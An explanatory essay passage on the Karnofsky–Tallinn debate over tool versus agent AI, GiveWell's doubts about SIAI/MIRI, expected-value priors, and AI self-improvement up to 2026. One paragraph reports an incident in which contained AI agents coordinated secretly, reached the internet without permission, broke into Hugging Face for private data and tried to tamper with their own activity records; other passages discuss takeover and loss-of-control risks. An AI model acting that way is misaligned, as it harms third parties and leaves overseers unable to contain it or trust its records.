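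In the comments, Karnofsky made a more precise proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical specification of an AGI by Marcus Hutter. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about it. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. He thought such experiments would work better than developing a theory of Friendliness in advance. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, using a vast collection of programs whose inner workings its users can't interpret. The users could have it optimise something in those inputs, but nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world.

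Even a safe tool AI might not remain a tool for long. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that a good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, including the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adds an economic reason. If human review takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. That argument is about performance and doesn't address safety, which was the basis of Karnofsky's case for tools.

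By 2016 Karnofsky had moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had expected that people would be able to see how a system reached its conclusions, but reinforcement learning seemed to make this extremely hard. He still saw potential in tools but thought it more likely than before that they would prove infeasible.

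### What developers built

In 2011 Karnofsky supported his view with the history of chess programs. He accepted that a program could in theory teach itself a game whose rules people fully understood, but said superhuman chess programs had mostly come from people writing the right algorithm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described a program that broke this pattern. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that earlier strong chess programs had all used hand-built knowledge of the game, but also that an AlphaZero network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero therefore left open Karnofsky's larger claim that trial and error wouldn't produce an AGI without a perfect simulation of the real world.

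He had thought the alternative was to understand general intelligence well enough to write it down. Developers have since made very general systems without doing either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers relied on internet data and expert examples, and more recently had models attempt math and coding problems and learn from which attempts succeeded.

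Karnofsky did better with his prediction that useful AI would first appear as an adviser. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's staff spent 2023 to 2025 asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying them into their own files. Agents then began to edit files themselves, and now they also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The amount of code each engineer added per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, and the models were also improving over the same period. Still, the increase is roughly what Branwen's economic argument would lead us to expect when people stop carrying out each suggestion by hand.

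Karnofsky had also written that people don't connect software to the world until they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives little support for this. It documents 30 widely used agents, all able to take actions through software tools with limited supervision. Developers released 24 of them, or gave them major new abilities to act, in 2024 and 2025. The index lists no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of their own. Companies may test more than they publish, but outsiders have little basis for confidence in the agents' safety.

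Tallinn's worry about side effects also looks better founded than it did in 2011. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents work on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These agents could act, so the incident is not direct evidence about a pure predictor. But it does show that a system can do harm while working on a task, even when its developers meant to contain it.

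Karnofsky's greatest fear, that an owner would use AI to seize power, remains a serious concern. Chan and colleagues list three main risks of a sudden acceleration in AI, including the erosion of checks on power and the loss of human control. But today's market looks more like Tallinn's competing groups than Karnofsky's single early winner. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied run on models from three rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

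Tallinn was right, too, that developers would use early systems to build later ones. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). People still choose the goals, so this is closer to Karnofsky's teams of people and computers than to a machine improving itself alone, but the AI now does much more than offer suggestions.

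Whether self-improvement can cause a takeoff is still uncertain. Chan and colleagues use a measure called the returns to research effort, r. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate as long as r stayed above 1, and historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. But the data are limited, and they also suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. This is close to Karnofsky's old objection that a machine might need long and costly trial and error to improve its own design. Much of the data needed to test it is available only inside AI companies.

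## Why Karnofsky did not recommend existential-risk charities, and how his view changed

Karnofsky's doubts about SIAI were partly about a general style of argument for giving. He explained some of these doubts in August 2010, nine months before the call with Tallinn, in the comments on GiveWell's post about the Singularity Summit. A reader had asked whether anyone who cares about total welfare must prefer even a small cut in existential risk to the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the claim, taken literally. He valued future generations, and he thought a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment. But he had discussed many proposals for reducing existential risk, and none had convinced him that it would help humanity survive more than everyday good works would, since those also leave humanity richer and more capable.

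He was also bothered by how "non-contingent" most of the arguments were. They would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people behind it, so a donor couldn't use them to tell a good project from a bad one.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, replied that a small probability doesn't make a gift foolish. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and Beckstead didn't think voting on those odds was a Pascal's Mugging. A donor with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce it by an expected one in a billion, which saves about seven lives even if only people already alive count. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve that. He admitted the analogy was imperfect,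 because a voter acts alongside millions of others and few people were working on existential risk.

Karnofsky objected to relying on huge payoffs when he had no sense of their probability, except that it seemed very low. If he trusted the figures, he said, he would pay to prevent a billion early deaths even if their probability was only one in a billion. Beckstead suggested setting a minimum probability. For example, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to be doing really well in 30 years, but he would put the odds at 1 in 1,000 or better. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably set any minimum for SIAI's probability of success, though someone confident that it was above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion. Tallinn's double-digit probability in 2011 was for an AGI disaster, not for SIAI's success.

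### Why a huge estimate may deserve little weight

In August 2011, two months after the emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky made a more formal argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), for which Amodei worked out the mathematics. He criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses together and treat the product as the expected value of a gift. They should first combine the product with a "prior", he argued, meaning what they would expect from everything else they know.

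His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with one five-star review therefore scores about 3.8, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

Estimates of a charity's impact don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used normal distributions (bell curves) for both the prior and the error in the estimate. The adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the prior has a mean of 0, for an average charity, and a standard deviation of 1, then an estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 becomes 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 instead, the estimate becomes about 0.1.

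Karnofsky thought extravagant claims were usually of the less reliable kind. If an estimate X is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, its error has a standard deviation of about X. The adjusted value is then:

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

Estimates of 1, 10 and 100 become 0.5, about 0.1 and about 0.01. Above 1, a larger estimate produces a smaller result. By this reasoning, a mugger who threatens to harm one person deserves more attention than one who threatens to harm a hundred.

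The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, which rises without limit as X grows. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity Giving What We Can, questioned this assumption in the comments on GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky's November sequel. One of Ord's alternatives was a standard deviation equal to the square root of X, which gives an adjusted value of X/(1 + X). This levels off just below 1 and never falls. Karnofsky replied that with a proportional error, the chance that the true value is zero or less is the same for every estimate, which he thought was reasonable for back-of-the-envelope figures.

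In the sequel he also explained how more evidence could support a high estimate. If K independent estimates all equal X, the adjusted value is KX/(K + X²), so a hundred estimates of 10 give 5, while a single estimate of 10 gives about 0.1. In practice, he meant checking a charity's story from many angles. The achievements and endorsements he had asked SIAI for would have been checks of this kind.

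### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who worked for SIAI at the time of the February interview, argued in the comments that a normal prior was far too narrow, because it gives a charity only a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven standard deviations above the median. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Anyone who held such a prior would have to think the eradication of smallpox was more likely a hoax than a success.

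Shulman also argued that the prior leads to a stranger conclusion, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some work against extinction, such as tracking asteroids, does an immense amount of good per dollar. But the prior implies that almost certainly no charity does that much good, so humanity almost certainly has no such future. Shulman thought it absurd to infer this from intuitions about charities.

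Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, and said he had chosen it to keep the illustration simple. He thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of lives saved follows the bell curve, was quite defensible. He also expected most power laws, which make extreme successes much less rare, to lead to the same broad conclusions. He suggested that the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least an amount X of good falls faster than X rises, though he said he hadn't proved this.

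His guess was right for power laws. If that probability falls as 1/X², the prior has a finite mean, and the adjusted value returns to that mean as a rough estimate grows. If it falls only as 1/√X, the prior has no finite mean and the adjusted value keeps rising. Shulman's examples show that extreme successes are much more common than a normal prior allows, but they don't show which of these cases applies to charity. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) later used distributions with extremely fat tails, a step towards Shulman's view. The means were unrealistically high, so the model used medians, although GiveWell said its qualitative points also held for means.

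None of this rules out giving to reduce existential risk, as Karnofsky told readers who took the August post that way. He was arguing only against the claim that any imaginable chance of success makes such a charity the best one. He thought work on asteroids might be promising, for example. Amodei sounded more doubtful in his comments on the post. He took nuclear war and asteroids seriously, but thought most of the proposed dangers from future technology were too distant and poorly understood to act on. He didn't expect ever to have to choose in practice between an existential-risk charity and a poverty charity.

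### The 2012 case against SIAI

Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons for not recommending SIAI. Besides the dispute over tools and agents, he argued that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if SIAI switched on its AGI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers were still finding mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

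Much of the post was about SIAI as an organisation. Karnofsky still saw too few achievements and endorsements. He had watched two of its best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, speak at Singularity Summits, and got the impression that they disagreed with SIAI's specific views. SIAI's supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people. Karnofsky saw no good evidence of this, and he thought the belief made them too quick to blame disagreement on their critics' reasoning. Much of the staff's effort went into essays and rationality training, which had little obvious connection to building a Friendly AI. SIAI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

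Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably do more for SIAI's mission than donating, though he thought the case for SIAI having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. He still called reducing existential risk a "relatively high-potential cause". He did not think SIAI should be funded just because it was the only group working on a problem, so he suggested that donors committed to the cause set money aside for future organisations.

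Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, read a draft. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about SIAI's past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in its writing. Karnofsky counted this comment significantly in SIAI's favour. In a longer reply, Muehlhauser said SIAI had concentrated on building a community because it lacked the money and people for a serious research team. It had tightened its financial controls and won judgments against two former employees over the stolen money. He accepted that a Friendly AI would be very hard to build, but thought that not trying would be worse. He also expected reforming SIAI to be easier than starting a new organisation.

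### The missing counterarguments

Karnofsky had warmed to the cause by January 2014, when he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss strategy. In the edited record, MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he calls existential risks "a great opportunity" with not nearly enough funding. All three rejected simply multiplying huge stakes by tiny probabilities, and agreed that a donor has to ask how neglected a risk is. Karnofsky complained that people cited Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" as proof that existential risk comes first, even though Bostrom had not addressed that question. He still had less confidence than the other two in long-range plans, and thought people who simply tried to do good had a better record of improving the future.

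In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky said he changed his mind about AI mainly because he had been wrong about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of people who understand it, and that if such people ignored SIAI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that these counterarguments had something to do with tools and agents.

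Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SIAI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

The strongest evidence came from the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it got much favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI objectives that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools and agents. Friends in the field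 told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he considered his guess about hidden counterarguments refuted.

He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In February 2011 he had already noted that the people best placed to criticize SIAI's arguments might never have looked at them. He also came to care less about quick feedback. Studying the history of philanthropy, he found many impressive successes that had apparently been achieved without much of it.

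### Funding the cause, and MIRI

Karnofsky had learned that the experts' silence was a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but this gave him little evidence about whether MIRI could reduce it. Open Philanthropy considered the seriousness of the danger separately from MIRI's ability to reduce it. In 2015 it decided to help fund a research programme run by Tallinn's Future of Life Institute. It then examined MIRI's research at length before making a first grant to MIRI of $500,000 in 2016.

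MIRI chose five recent papers and results for the review. According to Open Philanthropy, eight outside academics and four technical advisors, including Amodei, took part. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. By one summary of the advisors' view, the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. Since such a prediction is equally consistent with good and bad work, outsiders were left with much the same difficulty as in 2011.

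Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its judgement and partly in recognition of MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, which went back to 2001. MIRI could also now explain what it would do with more money, including how many researchers it would hire, which SIAI's staff had not done in the 2011 interview. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and planned to double its research team again.

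The reviewers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, developers are pursuing transformative AI through deep learning, so this reservation looks sound.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists the next grant as $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. On balance, the advisors' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists another $2,652,500, and Open Philanthropy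 gave a further $7,703,750 in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, say that they have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and that too few people are able to choose more.

In 2021, Tallinn led the first large investment round in Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, but in 2023 he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company's staff in 2025.

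MIRI's researchers have moved in the other direction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development. This is close to Karnofsky's 2012 warning that even a careful team's attempt at a Friendly AGI would probably end in disaster. But Karnofsky proposed reducing that danger by building tools and experimenting with them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers would get a second chance after a failure.
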